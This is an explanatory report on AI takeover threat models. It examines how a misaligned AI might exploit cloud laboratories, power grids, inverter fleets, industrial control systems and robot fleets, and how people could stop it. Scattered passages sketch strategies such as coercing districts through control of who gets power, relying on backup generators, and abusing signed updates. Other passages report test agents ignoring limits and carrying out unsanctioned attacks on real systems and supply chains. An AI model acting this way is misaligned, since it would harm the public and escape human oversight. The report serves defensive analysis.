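Cloud laboratories offer the most direct way to turn written instructions into a physical experiment, but most handle only small amounts of liquid or powder, so they would do little directly to help an AI gain lasting control. An AI would mainly gain knowledge from them, which it could use to cause disruption or, in the worst case, to design the kind of engineered disease that RAND considered in its study of extinction. It would still need some other way to make and use whatever it had designed.

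Automated research could help an AI become self-sufficient by finding substitutes for materials it could no longer buy. But the laboratories depend on bought chemicals, plastic trays and instruments, and GPT-5 had to do without several ingredients because no supplier sold them.

This part of the bottleneck is unusually easy to protect because there are few providers. Regulating a few companies would cover most of the laboratories that outside customers can hire today, though according to the forum post, the rules would have to apply internationally to stop customers from switching to a supplier in another country. They would be harder to enforce once many universities and drug companies had their own laboratories.

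## Automated electricity grids

Grid software acts on a much larger physical scale than cloud laboratories, which handle small amounts of liquid. A few commands can cut the power to a city. But grids also power the data centres that AI runs on, so an AI that caused a blackout might switch itself off.

### How a grid stays balanced

Grids store little electricity, so power stations must always produce about as much as people are using. Operators judge the balance by the frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second. Most of mainland Europe shares one frequency, normally 50 hertz. If a power station in Poland fails, the remaining generators slow down slightly, and the frequency falls as far away as Portugal.

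ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, sets out the defences in its *System Defence Plan* (2022) and its *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves*:

1. Heavy spinning generators give up some of their energy as they slow, which limits the fall for the first few seconds.
2. Fast reserves, such as batteries and power stations running below full output, automatically supply more power.
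3. Slower reserves take over. Software calls on some of them, and operators order others, which must respond within 15 minutes.
4. If the reserves are too small and the frequency drops below 49.8 hertz, automatic switches disconnect hydroelectric pumps and businesses that have agreed to lose power.
5. Below 49 hertz, the switches start to disconnect ordinary customers.

For years, operators kept enough fast reserve to survive the sudden loss of 3 gigawatts (GW), about the output of two large nuclear reactors. In December 2025 they replaced the fixed figure with a calculation based on probabilities, but 3 GW is still a useful benchmark. When two French reactors stopped at once in 2023, Europe lost 2.66 GW and the frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz.

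Operators also have to keep the voltage within limits at every point on the grid. Voltage varies from place to place, so spare power in Germany cannot correct a high voltage in southern Spain.

### What software controls

Software and simple automatic devices already do much of the work of running an electricity grid. When a protective relay detects a fault, it opens a circuit breaker in a fraction of a second without human input. Control-room staff can also open and close breakers through industrial control systems, which are the computers that run physical processes in plants, pipelines and grids. Signals from a control centre adjust the output of many large power stations every few seconds.

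The newer part of the grid consists of small devices in homes and businesses. Solar panels and batteries need an inverter, which converts their current into the kind the grid uses. The IEA's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) puts global solar capacity at almost 3,000 GW, which supplies nearly 9 per cent of the world's electricity. Modern inverters usually have an internet connection and can coordinate with car chargers, heat pumps and air conditioners.

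Europe had about 337 GW of solar power in 2024, 65 per cent of it on roofs, according to *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a study by the risk consultancy DNV for the solar trade body SolarPower Europe. The trade body expects the European Union alone to have 816 GW by 2030. At full output, 200,000 rooftop systems of 5 kW each match one 1 GW power station.

Homeowners rarely manage these systems. Manufacturers, installers and energy companies often have remote access, and some companies run thousands of devices as a single "virtual power plant". In a test in California in July 2025, more than 100,000 home batteries supplied an average of 535 megawatts for two hours. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put North America's virtual power plant capacity at 37.5 gigawatts that year, although this includes cuts in consumption that businesses agree to make.

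*Example: a car that charges late*

A driver plugs in an electric car at 6 p.m. and asks for a full battery by 7 a.m. The charging company's software waits until after midnight, when demand is low. The driver saves money and the grid avoids an evening peak. But the charger draws 7 kilowatts, so if the software started charging about 430,000 such cars at the same moment, demand would jump by 3 gigawatts.

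### How much one manufacturer can reach

DNV used shipping data to estimate how much solar capacity each inverter maker could control. It assumed that a maker can reach 70 per cent of its devices, either directly or by sending them new software. The table applies that assumption to five of the largest suppliers.

| Maker | Shipped to Europe, 2015 to 2023 | Within remote reach | Compared with 3 GW |
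|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (China) | 114 GW | 80 GW | 27 times |
| Sungrow (China) | 54 GW | 38 GW | 13 times |
| SMA (Germany) | 30 GW | 21 GW | 7 times |
| SolarEdge (Israel) | 25 GW | 18 GW | 6 times |
| Fronius (Austria) | 17 GW | 12 GW | 4 times |

These figures are for capacity, and solar panels produce nothing at night. But Huawei's reachable inverters would pass 3 GW at only 4 per cent of full output, which they would probably exceed even on a dull winter day. A maker with 5 GW of reachable inverters would need them to run at 60 per cent of full output, which takes strong sunshine.

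The estimate is rough because the 70 per cent is an assumption, some of the inverters are no longer in use, and some are in countries such as Britain that have separate grids. Even if Huawei's true figure were a quarter of DNV's, it would still be more than six times the yardstick.

A loss of more than 3 GW would not necessarily cause a blackout. In ENTSO-E's simulations, the defences handled sudden imbalances of up to 5 per cent of demand, provided the grid did not split. That is 10 GW when demand is very low and about 22 GW at peak demand. The defences might cut power to some customers to preserve it for the rest. DNV also found the grid quite resilient to sudden losses of power, but was more concerned about rapid voltage changes, which could make other equipment disconnect. It left the detailed results out of the public version because they were too sensitive.

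Outside opinion is similarly mixed. In DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026), Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council says control of about 10 GW would be enough to cause major disruption. The council's members would gain from limits on Chinese rivals. DW's *Is EU solar energy at risk from a Chinese cyber threat?* (2026) reports that experts consider a Europe-wide blackout unlikely but think regional disruption is possible. Nobody is known to have used Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

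The European debate is mostly about China, and Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026) shows how firm EU policy has become. For a misaligned AI, the manufacturer's nationality would matter much less than who runs the manufacturer's servers. An AI that managed a German company's inverters, or wrote their software updates, would have authorised remote access to millions of panels.

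### Attacks in Ukraine and Poland

Hackers have cut off electricity on a large scale only a few times, and never for long.

| Event | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | Up to 6 hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | About a fifth of the city's consumption lost | Just over an hour |
| Poland, December 2025 | At least 30 wind and solar farms lost remote control, and one heating plant's turbine stopped | Customers kept their power and heat |

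The 2015 attack in Ukraine hit three regional power companies, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* reports that some areas had no power for six hours. *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, says that staff had to go to the substations and restore the supply by hand. They could do this because the breakers still worked and they knew how to operate them, even though the hackers had damaged the control system. A company that no longer employed people with this knowledge would have taken longer to recover.

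The Kyiv attack a year later used more adaptable software, as CCDCOE's *Industroyer* explains, but caused a shorter outage. Power was back by 1:05 a.m., according to C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017).

The Polish attack came on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, describes it as purely destructive. The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity. Security software blocked the attack at a large plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers.

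In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that the attackers had also reached a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. They stopped its steam turbine and water treatment, but staff restarted both before anyone lost heat. Investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in.

ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026) puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 GW, or 40 per cent of the 3 GW yardstick. CERT Polska says the attackers might have been able to interrupt generation at the wind and solar farms, but that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. The security company Dragos says in The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland’s power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says* that the attackers disabled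 some equipment beyond repair.

These cases support Maschmeyer's argument that attackers struggle to combine speed, intensity and control. Intruders were inside the larger Polish plant's network by the spring of 2025 but still failed there in December. An AI skilled at attacking industrial control systems could prepare attacks on many more sites at once, but it would still have to get past the same defences.

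### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

The most severe European blackout in over 20 years was an accident. On 28 April 2025 it cut off almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, which have nearly 60 million people, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) reconstructs the sequence:

- **12:32:57:** generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected in the province of Granada.
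- **12:33:16:** another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz.
- **12:33:17:** a further 928 megawatts disconnected across five provinces.
- **12:33:19:** the frequency in Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe.
- **12:33:21:** the power lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

The first three losses add up to about 2 GW, less than Europe's grid can normally survive. The trouble was voltage, which was already high in Spain. Many generators disconnected to avoid damage. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it higher and caused others. Automatic switches then cut off customers as designed, but this defence works against a shortage of power and could not stop the voltage from rising.

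Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but operators switched it by hand. About 58 per cent was in use at 12:32, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the blackout to a combination of many factors, including gaps in voltage control and differences in how generators were set up. The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance.

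Recovery took about two thousand times as long as the collapse. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, so engineers must begin with the few that can start on their own. Portugal had two, and both failed at first (ENTSO-E, 2025). They started at 16:11 and 17:26. The main Portuguese grid was complete again at 00:22 and the Spanish one at about 04:00. By 07:00 the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, had restored 99.95 per cent of demand (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

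The blackout is strong evidence that a fairly small failure can spread faster than people can respond, but weaker evidence that an attacker could cause a blackout on purpose, because this one depended on an unusual combination of conditions. An attacker would have to recognise or wait for such conditions. An AI that already helped to run the grid would be much better placed to do this than an outsider, since it would see the same data as the operators.

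### Where grid operators use AI

Most publicly known uses of AI on grids involve forecasting and planning. Britain's grid operator uses machine learning to predict solar output. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, began working with Google in 2025 on tools to process applications from new power stations. That same year, California's operator announced a trial of a language-model tool that picks out what engineers need to know from reports of planned outages. In all three cases, a person makes the decision.

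Since 2019 the French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which AI agents manage a simulated grid, mainly by rerouting power around overloaded lines. In one edition, agents earned points for warning a human operator when they were about to fail. The competitions show that AI can learn to make useful switching decisions, though only in simulation.

Some software acts without a person approving each action, mostly at the edges of the grid. Tesla's Autobidder, for example, decides when large batteries should charge or discharge and places bids in electricity markets. Programs like this work within limits their owners set, and they are much narrower than the general-purpose models that worry people who study AI takeover. There is no well-documented case of a transmission operator letting a general-purpose model open breakers on its own.

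This could change, because an operator who needs a minute to approve an action cannot stop a collapse that takes 24 seconds. ENTSO-E's panel recommends updating the automatic defences to handle fast voltage changes. Simple devices with fixed rules could do much of this, and a device that responds only to local voltage would be harder for a misaligned AI to misuse than one that takes commands from a central computer. AI is more likely to gain influence through slower decisions, such as which power stations to run tomorrow, where an operator may be free to reject its advice but have no time to check it.

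### An AI's own power supply

An AI that blacked out the grid it ran on could keep running only until its backup power ran out. In a typical data centre, batteries keep the servers running for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires enough fuel on site for at least 12 hours, and many operators store enough for one or two days. Sites that only train models may have less backup, because a training run can resume from a saved copy.

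A data centre with a full day's fuel and working generators would have outlasted every blackout described above, so those blackouts would have hurt people more than the AI. In a longer blackout, the AI would need fuel deliveries after the first day or two. A diesel generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so a 100-megawatt data centre would burn about 25,000 litres an hour. It would need about 17 tankers a day, each carrying 35,000 litres, and a 1-gigawatt site would need about 170. Somebody would have to drive the tankers, connect the hoses and keep a refinery running without grid power.

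Some new AI data centres have their own gas turbines, so they wouldn't need tankers, but they would still need a working gas network. During the Texas power crisis of February 2021, blackouts shut down some of the equipment that supplied gas to power stations, which made the shortage worse. An AI that kept its own servers running could also still lose its supply of new chips. Samsung's chip plant in Austin lost power during the same crisis and took about six weeks to return to near-normal output.

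Where an AI runs matters even more than whether it has backup power. An AI with copies in Virginia and Singapore would lose little by blacking out Spain. If it could choose which circuits to open, it could also keep its own data centre powered during a local blackout. Dependence on electricity therefore gives an AI good reason to avoid a long blackout across all the regions where it runs, but little reason to avoid short or local ones.

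A blackout would also cut the AI's links to other machines. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal, mobile networks failed across much of both countries as the batteries at their masts ran down. Drones and robots would lose their connections and have no power to recharge. A blackout would therefore disable much of the physical force that an AI planned to use after it.

An AI seeking lasting control would do better to keep the power on and decide who received it. With authorised access to a national grid, it could cut off a district that resisted and reconnect one that obeyed. The threat would be hard to ignore in winter and would not disrupt the AI's own supply. But workers could restore power by operating breakers by hand, as they did in Ukraine, unless the AI had people or machines guarding the substations. Homes with solar panels and batteries could hold out longer if the AI did not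 also control their inverters.

Grid automation alone would not make an AI self-sufficient, because software can reroute power around a broken transformer but cannot replace the transformer. Manufacturers can take two years or more to deliver a large one. Solar panels and batteries need much less daily labour than a coal-fired power station, so an AI trying to manage without people would probably prefer them. But their inverters often last only 10 to 15 years, and the AI would need factories to make new ones and machines to install them.

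## Whether an AI could take control of machines that others run

To decide which districts had electricity, an AI would need control of the grid. The grid's owner could authorise it to run the grid, or it could break in. AI models are quickly getting better at breaking in. Authorised access to heavy equipment seems to be spreading more slowly, but it would give an AI control that lasts longer and is harder to notice.

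### What owners have handed over

AI controllers have run industrial equipment for years, but each was built for one job and could do little else. In 2018 Google let an AI system adjust the cooling in some of its data centres. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors and chose new settings, which the local controls checked against safety limits. In 2022 a system from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran part of a chemical plant for 35 days. Amazon's DeepFleet, announced in 2025, coordinates the movements of the company's warehouse robots.

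Arguments about takeover mostly concern general models such as Claude and GPT, which can plan, write code and deal with people. These models seem to have more authority over physical equipment in laboratories than anywhere else. GPT-5 chose the experiments at Ginkgo, and AI agents write the instruments' code at AutoDNA. In most other places, general models advise people, write software or take part in trials. There is no well-documented case of an owner putting one in sole charge of a large vehicle fleet, a power station or a factory.

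Governments expect owners to hand more over to AI. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and counterparts in Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance is for owners who add AI to operational technology, the computers and devices that run physical processes. It lists benefits such as lower costs and better decisions, but warns that an AI's model of a process may drift from how the process behaves, and that AI may lead people or systems to bypass safety procedures. The guidance suggests that owners are interested, but it doesn't report how many have gone ahead. Nobody appears to publish a count of the machines that general models command.

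AI systems' authorised access to machines could grow much faster than the number of machines, because owners only have to connect machines that already exist. If Anthropic is right that its hardware standard cuts this work from weeks to hours or minutes, the main obstacle will be whether owners trust the AI.

### Tests on simulated industrial systems

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower. A model has to complete a multi-step attack on it without human help. In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed, though AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

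The first success came within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network was small and undefended, and the model began with a foothold inside it, so the result is a poor guide to how AI would perform against a well-run power station. However, much stronger models have come out since, so 3 in 10 probably understates what AI can now do on the same test.

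AISI's hardest test so far, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of a company that does sensitive research. Intruders often reach industrial equipment through an office network, so the result matters here too. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI set up stronger defences and did not plant a way in. Both OpenAI models in the title gained control of the research systems in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

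Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. She cautions that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a mistake in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

Private companies have tested AI on industrial systems more directly. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests in an isolated industrial laboratory run by the consultancy Booz Allen. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, found other approaches when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment. In one case, a model got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

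*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos gave 10 models information about possible targets and asked them to plan the steps of an attack. Frenos did not carry out the plans. Three models produced a successful plan in about 90 per cent of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 18 to 32 per cent, less than the 36 per cent of the best foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Frenos did not name the models, so readers cannot tell whether newer ones did better.

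Booz Allen and Frenos sell security services, so they gain customers when people worry about attacks. But other evidence is consistent with their claims. In a 48-hour industrial hacking contest in 2025 with more than 1,000 teams, an AI system briefly held first place and finished sixth, although its operators paused it halfway through.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 per cent. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

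### From tests to real intrusions

There is no well-documented public case of an intruder using AI to move physical equipment outside a test. The closest cases are data thefts. Anthropic says that in 2025 Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including chemical manufacturers. The hackers got into only a few of the organisations.

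In November 2026 the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. But Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that as of September software makers were issuing a record number of fixes and cyberattacks had not risen comparably.

Most of the tests measure what a model can do when asked to attack. A misaligned AI would have to attack without being asked, and there is now some evidence that models do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security challenge that AISI ran 122 times with internet access in the summer of 2026. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such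 as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials.

The agents had instructions to complete a security test, so the incidents are better evidence of models ignoring limits than of models seeking power. AISI's incident did not involve physical equipment either. But an agent that ignores limits while solving a puzzle might also ignore them while managing a warehouse.

AI's hacking skill is clearly growing faster than the number of machines. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The world's stock of factory robots grew by 9 per cent in 2025. There is no comparable figure for authorised access, but the lack of known cases outside laboratories suggests that it is also growing more slowly than hacking skill.

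An AI would still be better off getting the owner's permission to control a machine than breaking in, because its commands would then look normal and nobody would be trying to remove the AI.

### Stopping, redirecting and steering

Getting into a machine's computer does not give an AI full use of the machine. Vermeer and colleagues mention both disabling driverless cars to cause traffic jams and directing them into collisions, but these take very different amounts of control:

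| What the AI wants to do | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Stop machines | One harmful command or update, or sometimes just a broken link |
| Redirect them | A working link and the machines' own navigation software |
| Steer them | Live sensor data, a fast link and computing power for each machine |
| Give them new kinds of work | All of the above, plus suitable tools and often hands |

Stopping machines is easiest partly because engineers often program them to stop when something goes wrong, as the taxis in Wuhan did. An intruder only has to trigger that response and does not need to know where each machine is or what is in front of it.

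Redirecting machines takes more access but little extra computing. An AI that controlled a robotaxi company's dispatch system could send 1,000 cars to the same bridge, and each car would drive itself there. The cars would still try to avoid pedestrians, so this would block the bridge but not turn the cars into weapons.

Steering from a distance is much harder. With the signal delay that Waymo reports for its US centres, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour moves about four metres during a signal's round trip, not counting the time the AI takes to decide what to do. An AI could avoid the delay by installing its own software on the car, but the car's computer might be too small to run a very capable model.

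Steering many machines at once is even harder. If an AI steered 100,000 machines and each sent back one video stream of 4 megabits per second, the AI would have to receive 400 gigabits per second and have enough computing power to interpret all of it. A fleet operator might have the network links and servers for this, but an AI hiding on stolen servers probably would not, and the traffic could reveal the AI.

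### Interlocks and unfamiliar plants

An interlock is a device that prevents a dangerous action even if the main control computer commands it. Some interlocks are purely mechanical. A spring-loaded valve on a boiler opens when the pressure gets too high, and no network message can hold it shut. An AI could still stop the boiler but would have trouble making it explode.

Other interlocks are computers, and attackers can sometimes reach them. In 2017 hackers got into the safety computers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The computers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which exposed the intrusion. The hackers had apparently wanted to do more than shut down the plant, but they did not succeed.

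Staff sometimes switch off an interlock for maintenance or because it keeps raising false alarms. An AI with authorised access that scheduled the maintenance could recommend switching it off more often, so it might not need to defeat the interlock. CISA warns about the bypassing of safety procedures, and this is one way it could happen.

Plants also differ. Two water companies may buy the same controller and connect it to different pumps, so a command that empties a tank at one site might do nothing at the other. Booz Allen's result suggests that AI could learn an unfamiliar site much faster than human attackers have, since its models worked on systems that were new to them. But that was in a laboratory, where a mistake had no consequences.

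Suppose an AI attacks 20 plants, with the same 3 in 10 chance of success at each that Mythos Preview had against Cooling Tower. If the attempts are independent, it will succeed at about six plants on average, which may be enough for serious disruption, but it will almost never succeed at all 20. Even with a 90 per cent chance at each plant, it would succeed at all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time. A plan for lasting control that depended on holding every plant would therefore probably fail.

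Sabin notes that unexpected network traffic can disrupt industrial equipment, so even an unsuccessful attack might interrupt a service. A clumsy AI could cause such an interruption while trying to gain control, and would alert the staff by doing so.

### One supplier, many machines

Differences between sites protect machines much less when one company updates them all. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. The accident is very good evidence that one update can stop millions of machines in many industries, but not that anyone could have controlled them, because the computers stopped working.

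The SolarWinds intrusion of 2020 is a better guide to a deliberate attack. Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a software company, and about 18,000 customers installed it. US officials later said the hackers went on to compromise about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The hackers probably chose the most valuable targets, and each further intrusion took skilled work and risked exposing the rest. An AI would be less short of skilled labour, but it would face the same risk of exposure.

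Makers of physical machines can reach very large numbers of them in the same way, as Tesla does with its cars and Huawei probably could with its solar inverters in Europe. Many of the servers these machines connect to are probably in data centres owned by Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which together have roughly 60 per cent of the cloud market. Customers of the same cloud provider cannot normally reach each other's systems, so an AI would have to control the provider's own systems to take advantage of this concentration.

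Many devices accept only software that carries the maker's digital signature, which is very hard to forge. This protects well against outsiders but not against an AI that writes the maker's software, because the maker would sign that AI's code. Testing an update on a few machines first might not help either, since a harmful instruction could stay inactive until every machine had received it.

AI models have already shown some tendency to make supply-chain attacks, which compromise a supplier in order to reach its customers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests that asked the model only to complete a security exercise. GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. Another AI model simulated every system that GPT-6 Astra attacked. AISI had also switched off the filters meant to block such behaviour,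 so the public version should do this less often.

Vermeer and colleagues recommend setting minimum security standards for robots and favouring specialised designs over general-purpose ones. Specialisation helps even if the security fails, because a hijacker could do little with a robot that can only carry crates.

### Fixing flaws with the same AI

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. In a two-week exercise described in July 2026, AISI used several leading models to search its own cloud systems for configuration errors. Its staff found and fixed several real problems.

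However, Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's agent can break something and move on, but a defender's agent that makes a mistake may damage the system it is supposed to protect.

The difference is greatest for physical equipment. A company can often update its office computers overnight and undo the change if something fails, but a power station may have to stop generating before engineers can replace its controllers' software, and faulty software could damage a turbine. Industrial equipment often stays in use for decades, sometimes after its maker has stopped writing updates. Sabin adds that many operators are short of staff and money, and testing or upgrading their systems can interrupt essential services.

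*Example: a flaw found in October*

An AI model finds a flaw in the controllers that run a water company's pumps. The maker issues a fix within a week. To install it, the company must stop each pump, and its only spare is away for repair, so it waits six months for its planned maintenance in April. Until then, the controllers still have a flaw that anyone who has read the maker's announcement knows about.

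If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, it would grow about 2.4-fold during that wait. AISI also found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Freely available models might therefore be able to exploit a flaw by April that only a few restricted models could exploit in October.

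Old flaws may be a bigger problem than new ones. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a June 2026 speech in which the NCSC's head said attackers will probably use AI by 2028 to exploit known weaknesses in outdated infrastructure on a large scale. There are early signs of this. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a report showing that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on controllers that water utilities use. In POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), Siemens Energy, which sells equipment to power companies, says AI needs 15 minutes to exploit a flaw.

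Connecting more equipment to its maker would speed up repairs, as over-the-air updates have for cars, but it would also let a harmful update reach every machine at once. Owners could reduce this risk by requiring a person on site to approve each update, though this would slow repairs. The delay would be small for a pump or turbine that has to stop for the installation anyway.

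## Whether people could stop the machines

If a harmful update got past these checks, people would have to stop machines that an AI already controlled. RAND has asked officials and analysts to work out how they would do it.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. Participants played the principals of the US National Security Council, who advise the president in a crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. One group was all officials, and another had only one.

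RAND set the scenario in the near future and divided it into two turns:

1. A cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.
2. A week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and are taking control of factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

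In every run, the players badly wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the best responses to China and to a rogue AI were incompatible. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and try to stop China from moving against Taiwan, but if the attacker was a rogue AI, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks. A few steps made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

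The players wanted to shut down the riskiest machines and leave the others running, but they lacked the means to do it. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They wanted a list of infrastructure to unplug, but had to start from the government's list of critical sectors, which names whole industries such as energy and water. They also asked for stop switches inside the machines, manual backups, and a way to talk to companies and allies if the AI had compromised the telephone network.

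By the second turn, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. Their ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Some thought civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous. Others objected that this could wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

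*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts: an electromagnetic pulse high above the Earth, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI. The first two would also disable many of the phones, payment systems and control rooms people would rely on.

The exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is or how far the agents would spread, because RAND wrote those details into the scenario. RAND also withheld the attacker's identity, so players were almost certain to ask for it. Nobody tried to switch off a real machine, but the players included former deputy secretaries and other former senior security officials, who would probably have known if the government had a plan for shutting down robots. Smith and colleagues proposed further runs in which players would have some of the missing tools,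 to find out which ones help.

### Ways to stop a machine

Many machines already have some way for people to stop them. Against a misaligned AI, it matters whether that method still works when the AI controls the machine's software.

| Method | Does it work if an AI controls the software? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Switch that cuts the power | Yes | Somebody has to reach each machine |
| Remote stop command | Only if it acts on separate hardware | Whoever seizes it can stop the whole fleet |
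| Automatic safe stop | Only if it acts on separate hardware | Stopped machines can get in the way |
| Manual operation | Yes, if manual controls bypass the software | Trained staff |
| Disconnection from the network | It blocks new orders but leaves harmful software in place | No remote repairs or monitoring |
| Updates only by cable | No, but it makes hijacking harder beforehand | Slower security fixes |

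Physical switches are the most dependable way to stop the machines, but also the slowest. If 50 crews each reached and switched off a car every 15 minutes, they would need six hours to stop the roughly 1,200 Waymo cars around San Francisco. Household robots behind locked doors would take much longer.

A remote command could stop the same cars in seconds, but an AI that seized the command could stop them too. The AI might need nothing else to cause disruption, as the stoppage in Wuhan suggests. The command would be much less useful to it for lasting control, because a stopped robot cannot guard anything. A remote stop therefore makes disruption easier and lasting control harder. Manufacturers could reduce the danger by giving the stop command its own receiver that could not steer the machine or change its software.

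Vermeer and colleagues would require mobile robots to have such receivers, along with an encrypted channel through which an authorised person could direct them away from danger. In their ranking, a failing robot's first priority is to avoid people, its second is to avoid critical infrastructure, and its third is to go somewhere safe and wait for repair. A delivery robot can often stand still, but a drone has to come down, and may have to crash where it will do the least harm.

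They also suggest that robots should accept updates only while they are at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. Like a digital signature, this would help against intruders but not against an AI that wrote the manufacturer's software. A fleet that plugged in once a day would take about a day to receive any update, including an urgent security fix. That delay might give people time to notice a fault in the first machines updated, if the fault appeared immediately.

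### Running without the network

Governments have done more to prepare power and water companies for disconnection from other networks than to prepare for a robot shutdown. *CI Fortify* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, encourages operators of critical infrastructure to be able to cut their vital control systems off from all other networks for three months without interrupting critical services, and to be able to rebuild those systems quickly.

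CISA launched its own version of the programme in May 2026, which the American Hospital Association (2026) describes as a way to keep essential services running instead of shutting down completely. In July, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with Australia and other partners on how to isolate the systems. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, written for water companies, recommends mapping every connection, including suppliers' remote access, and keeping a paper copy of the plan.

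*Example: a pump that needs permission*

Suppose a water company disconnects its control system from the internet during an attack. The pumps keep running, but a control computer fails on the fourth day. The staff have a spare and a backup of the settings, but the spare's software won't run until it has checked its licence with an online server. The staff have to work the pumps by hand or reconnect the system.

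The law firm Crowell notes that CISA wants operators to find such dependencies in advance. CISA also wants staff to practise manual operation in drills, because a written plan may omit a step that nobody has tried.

Disconnecting the machines works against an AI with authorised access, as it does against an intruder, if the AI runs in a distant data centre. But a company that had given an AI most of its daily decisions might struggle for three months without it. Somebody would also have to decide to disconnect, and might see no reason to until something went visibly wrong.

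### RAND's three layers of protection

Vermeer and colleagues arrange protection against hijacked robots as a pyramid. The base is safe design. Robots should tolerate damage and software faults, and people should monitor the crucial steps of any hazardous job. The middle layer is security against both hacking and physical tampering. The top layer is law, including liability for manufacturers, compulsory standards and bans on the riskiest uses, such as arming civilian robots or fully automating the production and delivery of hazardous materials.

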